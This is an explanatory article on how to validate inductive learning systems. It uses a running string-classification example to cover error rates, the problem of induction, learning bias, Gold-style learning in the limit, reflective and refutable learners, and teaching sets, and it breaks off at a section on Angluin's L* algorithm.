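# Validating inductive learning systems: how to test whether a learner has found what it claims

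## What does an inductive learner claim, and what would count as checking it?

An inductive learner is a procedure that takes a finite number of examples and returns a rule for cases it has not seen. A spam filter, for instance, takes old e-mails that a user has marked as spam or wanted and returns a rule for sorting new ones. People mostly use such procedures when they cannot write the rule themselves. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the examples of driving and speech recognition, which people do routinely but cannot explain well enough to program.

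Validating a learner means gathering evidence on whether the learner, or a rule it has returned, does what its makers claim. This is difficult because evidence from cases already examined has to support a claim about cases nobody has looked at yet.

An example is an input together with its correct answer. The target rule is the rule that generates the correct answers; the learner does not have it, and often nobody does. The hypothesis, or learned rule, is the rule that the learner returns. An unseen case is an input that was not among the examples used for learning. Talking about a target rule assumes that the input determines the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with a newcomer to a Pacific island who learns to pick tasty papayas by colour and softness. They later drop the assumption, because two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. The assumption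 holds in the small example that follows.

### Two rules for strings of a and b

Dötsch, Grieser and colleagues (2000), in *Formal Concepts of Learning Systems Validation in Use*, tested learners on a simple kind of rule called a containment decision list, which classifies strings of letters. Each entry in the list pairs a short string with a verdict, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. An input gets the verdict of the first entry whose string occurs in it as an unbroken run. The last entry always holds the empty string, which occurs in everything, so every input gets a verdict.

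Their illustration is the list [(*aab*, 1), (*aa*, 0), (empty, 1)], over the letters *a* and *b*. The string *baab* contains *aab*, so the first entry accepts it. The string *baa* does not contain *aab* but does contain *aa*, so the second entry rejects it. The string *bab* contains neither, so the last entry accepts it. The rule therefore accepts a string if it contains *aab* or does not contain *aa*. This rule will serve as the target.

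Suppose a learner returns a simpler rule, the rival, which accepts exactly the strings that don't contain *aa*. As a list, the rival is [(*aa*, 0), (empty, 1)], which is the target without its first entry.

| String | Contains *aa*? | Contains *aab*? | Target | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | accept | accept |
| *a* | no | no | accept | accept |
| *b* | no | no | accept | accept |
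| *aa* | yes | no | reject | reject |
| *ab* | no | no | accept | accept |
| *ba* | no | no | accept | accept |
| *bb* | no | no | accept | accept |
| *aab* | yes | yes | accept | **reject** |

The two rules agree on all seven strings of length 0 to 2. They disagree on exactly the strings that contain *aab*, starting with *aab* itself, and there are infinitely many of these. Even a well-designed learner could return the rival. Given the seven short strings as examples, any learner that prefers the shortest fitting list will choose the rival, because it is the only list with as few as two entries that fits them.

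How bad is the rival? The question has no answer until someone says which strings will turn up, and how often. A distribution is a statement of that kind: it gives the probabilities with which different cases occur. The error rate of a learned rule is the probability that the rule is wrong on a case drawn from a stated distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write it as

L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D,

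where h is the hypothesis, f the target and D the distribution. If D makes all strings of length 3 equally likely, the rival's error rate is 1 in 8. At length 4 the strings containing *aab* are *aaba*, *aabb*, *aaab* and *baab*, which makes 4 in 16. At length 10 they number 792 of 1,024, and the rival is wrong 77 per cent of the time. On strings of length 2 or less it is never wrong.

### Why fitting the examples proves nothing by itself

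The learner's makers cannot compute the error rate, because they know neither D nor f. They can compute the training error, which is the share of the training examples that the hypothesis gets wrong. A training error of zero does not by itself show that the learner has succeeded.

A learner that only stores its examples can make no errors on them and still fail on new inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that stores every e-mail the user has marked as spam, bins a new e-mail if it matches a stored one, and lets everything else through. It makes no mistakes on the stored e-mails but has no basis for judging a new one. In the formal version, the hypothesis returns the stored label for any input that appeared among the examples and 0 for any other. They apply it to papayas whose features are uniformly distributed over a square, with the tasty ones filling an inner square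 of half the area. Any finite set of papayas has probability zero under this distribution, so the stored examples never help, and the learner labels every new papaya 0, meaning not tasty. Its training error is zero for any sample, but its error rate on new papayas is one half.

The same thing happens with strings. Four rules fit the seven short strings perfectly but make different numbers of mistakes on the eight strings of length 3. A memorising learner that rejects every string it has not stored makes six, because the target accepts six of the eight. A memorising learner that accepts every new string makes two, on *aaa* and *baa*. The rival makes one, and the target makes none.

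A perfect fit is weak evidence by itself, because a learner can achieve one just by storing the examples. The fit carries some weight if the learner was limited in advance so that it could not have fitted just any set of answers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's remedy is to choose a restricted set of candidate rules before seeing the data and let the learner pick only from that set. A learner confined to two-entry lists, for example, would fail on most ways of labelling the seven strings. Even with such a limit, fitting the examples does not guarantee that the rival is correct. But if the examples are free of mistakes, a hypothesis that gets even one of them wrong is not the target.

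### Three different claims

When people say that a learner works, they may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

They may mean that this learned rule is exactly the target, so it gives the correct answer on every possible input. One wrong answer refutes the claim, but establishing it takes a proof, or a set of tests and a proof that those tests suffice, because there are usually infinitely many possible inputs. For containment decision lists, a program can do the proof if it has both the learned list and the target list. The strings that such a list accepts form a regular language, a set that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and a program can decide whether two regular languages are the same. Dötsch and colleagues used this method to judge the hypotheses in their experiments. But the program needs the target,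 and someone who already has the target in writing seldom needs a learner.

A more modest claim is that the learned rule has a low error rate on a stated distribution. This can be checked with fresh cases that are drawn from the same distribution, were not used in learning, and come with correct answers. The checker needs only a way to find the right answer for each sampled case, such as tasting the papaya, and not a written definition of the target. A rule that is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time can still make a mistake on the sample, and a worse rule can get a run of correct answers by luck. The result is therefore always a bound on the error rate that holds with some stated confidence. The bound tightens as the sample grows, and it applies only to the distribution that was sampled.

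The last claim is that the learner will find the right rule for every target in a stated class, so it concerns the learner rather than any particular rule it has returned. Dötsch and colleagues set out such a validation problem as a triple of a class of targets, a learning algorithm and a criterion of success. The criterion defines what counts as finding the right rule. Under learning in the limit, the learner must settle on a correct rule after finitely many examples, with no signal that this has happened. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a statistical alternative that allows some error. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's definition, for any tolerated error rate ε and risk of failure δ, there is a number of examples that suffices for the learner to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error rate at most ε. The same number must suffice for every distribution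 and every target in the class.

The strings show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. If only strings of length 2 or less ever turn up, the rival has an error rate of zero but is still not the target. A learner might return the rival after the seven short strings and switch to the target as soon as it sees *aab*. Calling its earlier hypothesis exact would be wrong, yet the learner may still succeed on every target in the class. A program that ignores its examples and always prints [(*aab*, 1), (*aa*, 0), (empty, 1)] returns exactly the right rule in this instance, but it is useless as a learner.

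A mathematical proof about the algorithm can establish a claim about a whole class of targets, but tests cannot cover the whole class because any series of tests is finite. In *Towards TCS Concepts for Characterizing Expertise in Learning Systems Validation*, Grieser, Jantke and Lange (1998) point out that the class usually has infinitely many members, and that each member is itself an infinite object, with an answer for every possible input. They conclude that "validity statements are necessarily approximate".

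Dötsch and colleagues ran experiments that give an idea of how much tests can still show. They compared FIND, an algorithm that Sakakibara and Siromoney designed for containment decision lists, with IB2′, a case-based learner that keeps selected examples and classifies a new string by its similarity to them. They picked two target lists by hand. For the one over *a* and *b*, they drew 100 random sequences of 2,000 examples each from the 255 strings of length 7 or less. They scored each learner's hypothesis after 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples on all 8,191 strings of length 12 or less, most of which were longer than any the learner had seen.

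After the full sequences, FIND's hypotheses were equivalent to the targets, while IB2′ never produced a correct one. FIND's success is conclusive for these two targets and these sequences of examples, because FIND keeps a hypothesis for as long as it fits the data and so will never abandon a correct one. IB2′'s failure is less conclusive. It might in principle have reached a correct hypothesis after the 2,001st example, which is presumably why the paper only conjectures that it is "rather invalid". The general results for both learners came from earlier work. Sakakibara and Siromoney had proved that FIND learns every containment decision list, and a theoretical analysis had shown that IB2′ fails on some lists with some orders of examples.

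### Validation and verification

Software engineers have long separated two ways of checking a system. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) repeats definitions from earlier work, in which verification "means building the system right" and validation "means building the right system". Verification checks a program against its specification, the written statement of what it must do, while validation checks whether the program meets its users' needs. The distinction goes back at least to a 1984 article by Barry Boehm, whose definitions a UC Irvine course teaches.

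Where a full specification exists, the gap between the two is small. O'Keefe and O'Leary's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, written for a language with an international standard. If it mistranslates a single legal program, it is invalid. They contrast this with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. These are also models of human knowledge, and a bug-free program may still embody a mistaken model. Learners, too, are both software and models. The memorising spam filter is the wrong system, but it could pass any verification of its code, since it stores and looks up e-mails exactly as its designer intended.

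Learned rules are usually validated rather than verified because there is no complete description to verify them against. Dötsch and colleagues say that verification is limited by the difficulty of finding a sufficiently complete formal description, and they accept that validation gives less definite results. Their own experiments avoid this problem only because they wrote the targets themselves. Much the same is true of present-day systems. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, bases verification on specifications and validation on the requirements of an intended use, so whoever validates a system must know its use and context. It adds that formal verification of large models "is not generally achievable" and that some requirements are hard to make precise enough to verify. A further NIST draft framework, from 2026,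 invited comments on how to define both terms for AI, with a deadline of 6 October according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Sometimes a partial specification is available, and verification can then do some of the checking. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft technical specification on checking AI systems, includes formal methods for proving particular properties of a system, such as robustness. Such a proof is useful, but it establishes only that property. In the string problem, someone who knew only that every string without *aa* must be accepted could prove that the learned rule meets this requirement, but the target and the rival both meet it, so the proof would not distinguish them.

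## Why can no finite set of examples settle which rule is right?

Both the target and the rival fit the seven strings of length 0 to 2. The string *aab* rules out the rival, but other rules give the right answer on *aab* and the wrong answer on later strings. However many examples a learner has, infinitely many rules fit all of them but give different answers on later cases. Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone built a learning program.

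### Hume and Goodman

David Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) what justifies a conclusion about things that nobody has observed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on the assumption that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones.
2. An argument for this assumption must rest either on logic alone or on experience.
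3. Logic alone cannot establish it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course.
4. An argument from experience would be that the assumption has held so far and will therefore go on holding. But this is itself an inference from observed to unobserved cases, so it relies on the assumption it is meant to support.
5. Therefore every argument for the assumption either fails or is circular.

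Hume attributed such inferences to habit and did not expect people to stop making them. His argument still applies to validation. Someone who trusts a spam filter tomorrow because it sorted last month's e-mails correctly is relying on the first premise.

Karl Popper replied that science can do without inferences of this kind, because scientists propose theories, try to refute them and keep the ones that survive. Wesley Salmon objected that people also need predictions to act on, and that usually more than one theory has survived. The target and the rival both survived the seven short strings, and Popper's method gives no reason to trust one over the other about *aab*.

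In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman accepted that some inferences to unseen cases are good and asked how to tell which. He invented the word "grue", which he defined using a future date *t*. An object is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green.
2. By the definition, every one of those emeralds has also been grue.
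3. If a regularity among examined cases is enough to support extending it to the rest, the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
4. The two statements contradict each other about any emerald that nobody examines before *t*.
5. Therefore a regularity among examined cases is not enough to support a prediction.

Goodman pointed out that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the language one starts from, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself show that the word is contrived. Let "bleen" be the counterpart of "grue", with blue and green exchanged. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so for that person "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used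 for making predictions.

A preference for short rules has the same weakness, because which rule is shortest depends on the language used to write them. The rival is shorter than the target when the basic test is whether a string contains a given run of letters. A second language could instead have two basic tests, T for "the target accepts the string" and S for "the string contains *aab*". In this language the target is T, and the rival is "T and not S". From the same seven examples, a learner that prefers the shortest description would return the rival in the first language and the target in the second. Nobody would think of the second language without already having the target, but the examples give no reason to reject it.

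Hume questioned any inference from observed cases to unseen ones, so his argument would apply even if only one rule fitted the data. Goodman's argument applies even to people who accept such inferences, because they still have to choose among incompatible rules that all fit the data, and "carry on as before" describes every one of them.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Computer scientists met Goodman's problem in practice. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell used "bias" to mean any basis, other than fit with the examples, for choosing one rule over another. A learner with no bias can't classify anything beyond its examples. Suppose it keeps every rule that fits the seven short strings and lets those rules vote on *aab*. The vote is a tie, because for each rule that accepts *aab* there is another that rejects it and gives the same answers on every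 other string.

Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines bias more exactly, as the set of assumptions that, added to the examples, would make the learner's answers logical deductions. For a learner that returned the rival, the assumption might be that the target is a list with at most two entries. Together with the seven labelled strings, this implies that *aab* should be rejected, which is a valid deduction from a false assumption.

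David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) shows that no bias is better than the others on average over all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight. People call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. In the string example, once the seven short strings have their labels, the eight strings of length 3 can still have 2⁸ = 256 different sets of correct answers. Each set can be paired with the set in which every answer is reversed. Whatever a predictor answers for a string, it is right in exactly one set of the pair. It therefore gets 8 out of 16 answers right over each pair, and averages 4 out of 8 over all 256 sets.

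| Predictor | Right answers out of 8, if the target is correct | Right answers out of 8, if every answer is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 8 | 0 |
| Rival | 7 | 1 |
| Memoriser that accepts new strings | 6 | 2 |
| Memoriser that rejects new strings | 2 | 6 |

Testing the rules first does not help. Suppose a validator looks up the correct answers for four of the eight strings and keeps whichever of two rules did better on them. If all 256 sets are equally likely, these four answers carry no information about the other four, so the rule the validator keeps will get two of those right on average.

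The usual reply is that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible labellings. There are 2,047 binary strings of length 10 or less, so they can be labelled in 2²⁰⁴⁷ ways, and programs shorter than 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these labellings. If every labelling were equally likely, the chance that the correct one followed any rule that short would be less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁴⁷. People do find short, useful rules for many things, so an even spread is an implausible picture of the world.

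This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that future problems will be like past ones and that the learner's bias favours the rules that actually occur. An uneven spread doesn't guarantee the second assumption. If the reversed answers in the table were the common ones, the spread would be very uneven, but the best of the four predictors would be the memoriser that rejects everything new. The evidence for both assumptions is that learners with certain biases have worked well so far, which brings back Hume's fourth premise.

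Some philosophers have tried to avoid the circle by arguing that induction is the best policy available, whether or not it is reliable. They consider a forecaster who weights each available method by its past success. In the long run, such a forecaster does about as well as the best of those methods, and the proof makes no assumption about what the world is like. They then argue that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so the forecaster should now rely on it. Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises two problems for this second step. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it supports only a policy for choosing methods, and a validator could not use it to determine whether one particular rule is right about *aab*.

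### Learning in the limit

E. Mark Gold asked a different question in the 1960s. He did not ask which rule a learner should choose after a given set of examples. He asked whether it would ever settle on the right rule if the examples kept coming. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, survey the theory that grew out of this. Its targets are functions that take a natural number and return one, and that some program computes for every input. String rules fit this scheme if one numbers the strings, shortest first and then alphabetically, and writes 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The model works like this:

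1. Someone fixes a class of possible targets and picks one of them, *f*.
2. The learner receives *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on, one value at a time, without end.
3. After each value the learner outputs a hypothesis, which is a program.
4. The learner succeeds on *f* if its hypothesis stops changing after finitely many values and the final hypothesis computes *f*.
5. It learns the class if it succeeds on every function in it.

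The basic algorithm is learning by enumeration. The learner has a list of candidate rules that includes every target in the class, and it always outputs the first candidate that agrees with all the data so far. Each wrong candidate listed before the target disagrees with it on some input, and that input eventually appears and eliminates the candidate permanently. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, and no correct example can eliminate the target, so the learner must end up with a correct rule. Every candidate must give an answer on every input, or the learner must have some other way to check it against the data, since otherwise the check might never finish.

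Suppose the candidates are containment decision lists, with fewer entries first and, among lists of equal length, fewer letters first. If the target is the rule from the running example, the learner's hypothesis changes at these points:

| String that arrives | Position in the sequence | Correct answer | Hypothesis from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1st | accept | [(empty, 1)] |
| *aa* | 4th | reject | [(*aa*, 0), (empty, 1)], the rival |
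| *aab* | 9th | accept | [(*b*, 1), (*aa*, 0), (empty, 1)] |
| *baa* | 12th | reject | [(*ab*, 1), (*aa*, 0), (empty, 1)] |
| *abaa* | 20th | reject | [(*aab*, 1), (*aa*, 0), (empty, 1)], the target |

Enumeration can be slow because it may make one wrong prediction for every candidate listed ahead of the target. Zeugmann and Zilles describe a faster method, due to Barzdin and Freivalds, that predicts the next value by majority vote among the remaining candidates. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them. With 1,000 accept-or-reject rules, voting makes at most 9 wrong predictions, while following the first candidate that fits can make 999.

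From the 20th string onwards, the learner in the table has the right rule and will never change it, but nobody watching can tell. A longer list that puts the entry (*bbbbb*, 0) in front of the target's three entries gives the same answers as the target on the first 62 strings and differs on the 63rd, *bbbbb*. If this list were the true rule, the learner would have behaved the same way up to that point and would have been wrong. A rule like this can always be built by taking a string longer than any seen so far and putting it at the front of the list with the opposite of the target's verdict. If the length of the entries were limited, only finitely many different rules would be possible, and a finite set of tests could be enough.

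### Three standards of success

Zeugmann and Zilles define several standards that a learner can meet, and three of them show how much a user can find out during learning.

- **LIM** (learning in the limit) is Gold's original standard, with no condition on the hypotheses before the final one.
- **TOTAL** adds that every hypothesis along the way must be a program that gives an answer on every input.
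- **FIN** (finite learning) requires the learner to signal when it has finished. The first time it outputs the same hypothesis twice in a row, that hypothesis must be correct and final.

Every class learnable under FIN is also learnable under TOTAL, and every class learnable under TOTAL is also learnable under LIM. In each case, the weaker standard also covers some classes that the stronger one does not.

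A TOTAL learner can imitate a FIN learner by outputting some fixed program that always answers, until the FIN learner repeats itself. The emeralds show that the reverse is not always possible. Write 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and let the class contain "always green" and, for every *t*, "green before *t* and blue from then on". Enumeration learns this class, and all its candidates give an answer on every input. A FIN learner that saw only green emeralds would at some point have to signal "always green" by repeating it, and the signal would be wrong if the next emerald were blue. Mathematicians call "always green" an accumulation point of this class, because other members agree with it for as long as one likes before they differ. No class that contains an accumulation point is learnable under FIN. Every rule in the class of all containment decision lists is an accumulation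 point, by the same trick as with *bbbbb*.

The difference between TOTAL and LIM comes from programs that may never stop. Each program that stops on every input has a function giving its running time on each input. A LIM learner can learn the class of all such functions by enumeration. To check whether a program takes exactly 50 steps on some input, it runs the program for 50 steps and sees whether it stops on the last one. No TOTAL learner can learn this class, at least under a mild condition on how running time is measured. If one could, we could write a program that feeds its own running times to the learner, computes what the learner's current hypothesis predicts for the next input, and then runs for longer than that. A TOTAL learner's hypotheses always give an answer, so the program would stop on every input, but each prediction of its running time would be too low.

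This matters to a validator who wants to test the hypotheses as they appear. A TOTAL learner's hypothesis returns an output for every input, so a wrong hypothesis will return a wrong output for at least one of them. A LIM learner may propose a program that never returns an output for some input, and no general method can distinguish such a program from a slow one. With either learner, the validator generally can't find out whether the current hypothesis is the final one.

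Some classes of functions fall outside even LIM. Zeugmann and Zilles give two classes that are each easy to learn, but no single learner can learn both. One contains all functions that are zero from some point on. The other contains the "self-describing" functions, whose first value is the number of a program that computes the whole function, so the learner only has to read that value. It follows that no learner can learn all computable functions, however many examples it gets. Gold's learners therefore also need a bias, which is the choice of a class. Some classes can be learned only by learners whose hypotheses sometimes contradict data they have already received, so fitting the examples is not always the right policy.

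Philosophers have also applied this framework to Goodman's problem, in a line of work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* connects with Putnam, Glymour and Kelly. One argument is that a learner should minimize the number of times it might have to change its mind. In the emerald class, a learner that predicts "always green" until it sees a blue emerald changes its mind at most once. A learner that has seen only green emeralds but predicts "blue from *t* on", for some future *t*, might have to change its mind twice. It would eventually have to switch to "always green" if the emeralds stayed green, and then switch again if a later one were blue. This reason to predict green doesn't depend on vocabulary, but it does depend on which rules count as possible. If the possible rules were instead that emeralds turn blue at one particular date, or that they depart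 from that pattern for good at some point, the same argument would favor predicting the turn to blue.

### Learners that judge their own competence

A learner that succeeds on every target in its class may still settle on a wrong rule when given a target from outside the class, and the user would see the same behavior as when it settles on a right one. It might help if the learner could signal that it cannot learn a target. There are two main ways to make this idea precise.

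Gunter Grieser's lecture slides, *Reflexive Induktive Inferenz rekursiver Funktionen*, introduce what he calls reflective learners with a guessing game. One player reveals the outputs of a secret rule, and the other guesses the rule and places a bet. The inputs 0 to 5 give the outputs 0 to 5, which suggests that the rule copies its input, but every larger input also gives 5. A sensible player would want to judge how far to trust the guess before betting.

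In Grieser's model a second program, the reflection function, accompanies the learner. After each example it outputs 1 if the data seem to be within the learner's competence and 0 if they do not. Data are acceptable if at least one function in the learner's class begins with them. *Reflective inductive inference of recursive functions* (2008), Grieser's journal paper on the subject, distinguishes four types of reflection:

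- Reflection in the limit must settle on 1 if the data come from a function in the class, and on 0 if they become unacceptable at some point. It may make finitely many mistakes first.
- Optimistic reflection must also never output 0 while the data are acceptable.
- Pessimistic reflection must instead never output 1 once the data are unacceptable.
- Exact reflection has to be both optimistic and pessimistic, so it makes neither mistake.

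Suppose a learner's class is the containment decision lists with at most two entries, and its examples come from the target. The rival fits the first eight strings, but no list with at most two entries fits the first nine. An exact reflection function would output 1 for each of the first eight strings and 0 from the ninth onward. An optimistic one could output its first 0 after the ninth string. A pessimistic one would output 0 at the ninth string but might also have done so earlier, while a list in the class still fit. A program can compute the exact function for this small class, because entries longer than every string seen so far make no difference, which leaves only finitely many lists to check. For some other classes, no program can decide whether the data are acceptable.

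Reflection can also fail to detect that the true rule lies outside the class. Suppose the emerald class excludes "always green" and contains only rules with a change of colour. If the emeralds then stay green for ever, the data never become unacceptable, because the change could still come later. Since no function in the class generates these data, reflection in the limit and pessimistic reflection may output anything, while optimistic and exact reflection must output 1 for ever. With the class of all containment decision lists, reflection is uninformative. Some list fits any finite set of labelled strings, because a list can contain every string seen, longest first, with its label. The data are therefore always acceptable, and a function that always outputs 1 counts as exact.

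How much a reflection requirement reduces what can be learned depends on the standard of success. Grieser reports that the types of reflection coincide under some standards and differ under others. Requiring reflection preserves the order of the standards by learning power, except that some become equal. Since the requirement can't make any new class learnable, a weaker standard that becomes equal to a stronger one must lose the additional classes it covered. An early theorem also limits the approach. Roughly, a class has a learner that normally trusts itself and recognises problems beyond its competence only if the class can be enlarged, within reason, until reflection is unnecessary.

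The other approach is refutable learning, which Mukouchi and Arikawa introduced in 1993. The learner must either learn or refuse each computable function. Jain, Kinber and colleagues (2001), in *Refutable Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, study Mukouchi and Arikawa's version, in which a refusal is final, and add two weaker ones. In all three, unlike in Grieser's approach, any hypothesis the learner settles on is correct, whatever the target was. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, had the same aim in earlier work on "reliable" learners, which should not mislead people by settling on a faulty program. Reflective learners can handle richer classes, as Jain and colleagues point out, but for some of those classes every learner settles on wrong hypotheses for infinitely many functions outside the class.

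Each version of refusal excludes some classes that a looser version allows:

| Version | How the learner refuses a function | A class it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| RefEx | It refuses once and stops for ever | Non-zero numbers for a while, then only zeros |
| WRefEx | It may change its mind finitely often, then refuses for ever | All functions that are zero from some point on |
| RelEx | It refuses infinitely often | The self-describing functions |

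In *Learning Recursive Functions Refutably*, Jain, Kinber and colleagues use the class in the first row to separate RefEx from WRefEx. A learner whose refusals are final can't refuse while it has seen only non-zero numbers, because zeros might still appear. If they never do, it can never refuse, so it would have to learn every computable function without a zero, which no learner can do. A WRefEx learner avoids this by refusing provisionally until a zero appears.

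WRefEx learning is impossible for any class that contains a continuation of every possible finite sequence of data, and the same argument applies to the class of all containment decision lists. At any stage, the answers seen so far could continue according to either of two different lists. The learner has to learn both, so at least one continuation must make it change its current output, whether that is a rule or a refusal. Repeating this step forever produces a computable sequence of answers on which the learner never settles. RelEx learning is possible for the lists, because the enumeration learner keeps changing its hypothesis forever when given a rule that no list expresses. This is a poor warning for a user, because the same learner also keeps changing its hypothesis before it reaches a complicated but correct list.

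Even the self-describing functions, which a FIN learner can learn by reading a single value, are not learnable under RelEx. The FIN learner assumes that the first value describes the function correctly. A RelEx learner can't assume this, because changing only the first value of any computable function can turn it into a self-describing one. If a learner sees only members of a set and must irrevocably reject every set outside its class, as in Mukouchi and Arikawa's version, then the class can't contain any infinite set.

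Final refusals work for some interesting classes, including the full emerald class. The learner outputs "always green" until a blue emerald appears, then switches to "blue from now on", and refuses permanently if a green one appears again. Only its refusal is certain, since the next emerald may always contradict a rule it has accepted. Jain and colleagues also prove that such a learner exists exactly when the class lies inside some learnable class for which a program can recognise every function outside that learnable class after finitely many values.

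## When can a finite set of tests prove a learned rule correct?

Suppose a learner has returned a rule, and a validator can look up the correct answer to any test. A finite set of tests proves the rule correct if the rule passes all of them and every other possible target gives a different answer from the rule on at least one test in the set. When there are infinitely many inputs, no finite set can do this unless something restricts the possible targets in advance.

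With such a restriction, two tests may be enough to identify one rule in an infinite class. Suppose the learner has returned the rival, which rejects exactly the strings that contain *aa*, and the validator is sure that the target is a containment decision list with at most two entries. The validator tests *a* and *aa*, and finds that the target accepts *a* and rejects *aa*. A list of this length either gives the same answer for every string, accepts exactly the strings that contain a particular run of letters, or rejects exactly those strings. The target can't be the first kind, because its two answers differ. It can't be the second, because any run that occurs in *a* also occurs in *aa*, so a list that accepted *a* would also accept *aa*. The target must therefore reject exactly the strings that contain some run found in *aa* but not in *a*, and the only such run is *aa* itself.

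But the target in the running example has three entries, so the conclusion is false. If the class includes containment decision lists of every length, no finite set of tests can prove any rule in it correct, because every rule is an accumulation point, meaning that for any finite set of tests, some different rule in the class agrees with it on all of them.

### Teaching sets

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how many cases it takes to single out a rule. They imagined a teacher who knows the target and chooses labelled examples for a learner. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled cases that no other rule in the class fits. The teaching dimension of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule needs the most cases:

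TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

A validator can use a teaching set for the learned rule as a test. If the target is in the class and agrees with every label in the set, the learned rule is the target.

Suppose the correct rule accepts every number from 1 to 100 that is at or above some threshold. If the learner says the threshold is 37, the validator tests 36 and 37. If the correct rule rejects 36 and accepts 37, no other threshold is possible. Finding an unknown threshold takes up to seven questions, because each question at best halves the remaining possibilities and 100 lies between 2⁶ and 2⁷. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses a threshold to compare ways of learning. The error shrinks roughly like 1/2ⁿ with *n* well-chosen questions and like 1/*n* with *n* random examples, while a teacher who knows the threshold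 needs only two examples.

Now suppose the target accepts either none of the 100 numbers or exactly one of them. A single test of 37 can certify "only 37", but certifying "none" takes all 100 tests because each one excludes only one alternative. If the validator skips 58, for example, the target could still be "only 58". It is similarly hard to certify that a program has no rare failures, because it could fail on any input that hasn't been tested.

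As Goldman and Kearns observe, one test is enough to exclude each alternative, so a class of N rules never needs more than N − 1 tests. This class has 101 rules and needs 100 tests, so no class of its size can be worse. The difficulty comes entirely from the rule "none", because without it every remaining rule has a teaching set of size one. The class is also easy to learn approximately. The number of random examples that PAC learning needs depends largely on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For this class it is only 1.

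Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard even when a short one exists. Each test excludes some of the alternatives, and the task is to exclude all of them with as few tests as possible. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the minimum set cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact algorithm. In other classes, some rules have no short teaching set. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved this for the class of fairly short formulas that combine yes-or-no variables using only "and" and "or", where the number of tests needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

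A validator can also choose the tests one at a time. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) does this for a finite class of formulas that describe sequences of events. Given two candidate formulas, a program searches for a sequence that they label differently and obtains its correct label. Each label excludes at least one candidate, so N candidates with different meanings again need at most N − 1 tests. If some sequences cannot occur in practice, candidates that differ only on those sequences cannot be told apart.

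### Judging a test set by what a learner could infer from it

Software testers reached a similar idea. In 1983 Elaine Weyuker proposed that a test set is adequate for a program if a learner could infer the program from the tests and their results. *The Practical Assessment of Test Sets with Inductive Inference Techniques* (Walkinshaw, 2010) describes learning and testing as inverse tasks, because a learner starts with examples and looks for a program, while a tester starts with a program and looks for examples that exercise it fully.

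Whether a test set is adequate depends on the learner. The learner that prefers the shortest fitting list infers the rival from the seven strings of length 0 to 2. Those seven strings are therefore an adequate test set for the rival, which passes all of them but is still wrong about *aab*. They are inadequate for the target, but the first 20 strings are adequate because the same learner settles on the target at the 20th. Those 20 strings are enough only because this learner prefers the shortest fitting list. A teaching set has to work for every learner whose hypotheses fit the data, and the target has no finite teaching set in the class of all containment decision lists.

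Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) connect this work to two notions of correctness that Budd and Angluin distinguished in 1982. In the first, a correct program already exists, and the tests must show that the program under test is equivalent to it. In the second, at least one of a known set of alternative programs is correct, and the tests must eliminate the wrong ones, much as a teaching set does. Under either notion, a set of tests is sufficient only if every program that passes it computes the same function as the correct one. When the programs are arbitrary, no algorithm can decide this in general.

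Walkinshaw also objects that exact inference is impractical because it requires a vast number of tests. He proposes PAC learning as the standard instead, so that a test set can be adequate even if the inferred program has small errors. Weyuker wrote in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy* (1986) that testing is meant to uncover errors and that an adequacy criterion assesses how well someone has tested. A program that passes an adequate test set may still be incorrect.

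### Equivalence queries

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns the behaviour of a finite-state machine by asking questions. Such a machine reads a string one letter at a time, is always in one of finitely many states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. The rival needs three states: one for strings without *aa* that do not end in *a*, one for strings without *aa* that end in *a*, and one for strings that contain *aa*. The target needs a fourth state for strings that contain *aab*.

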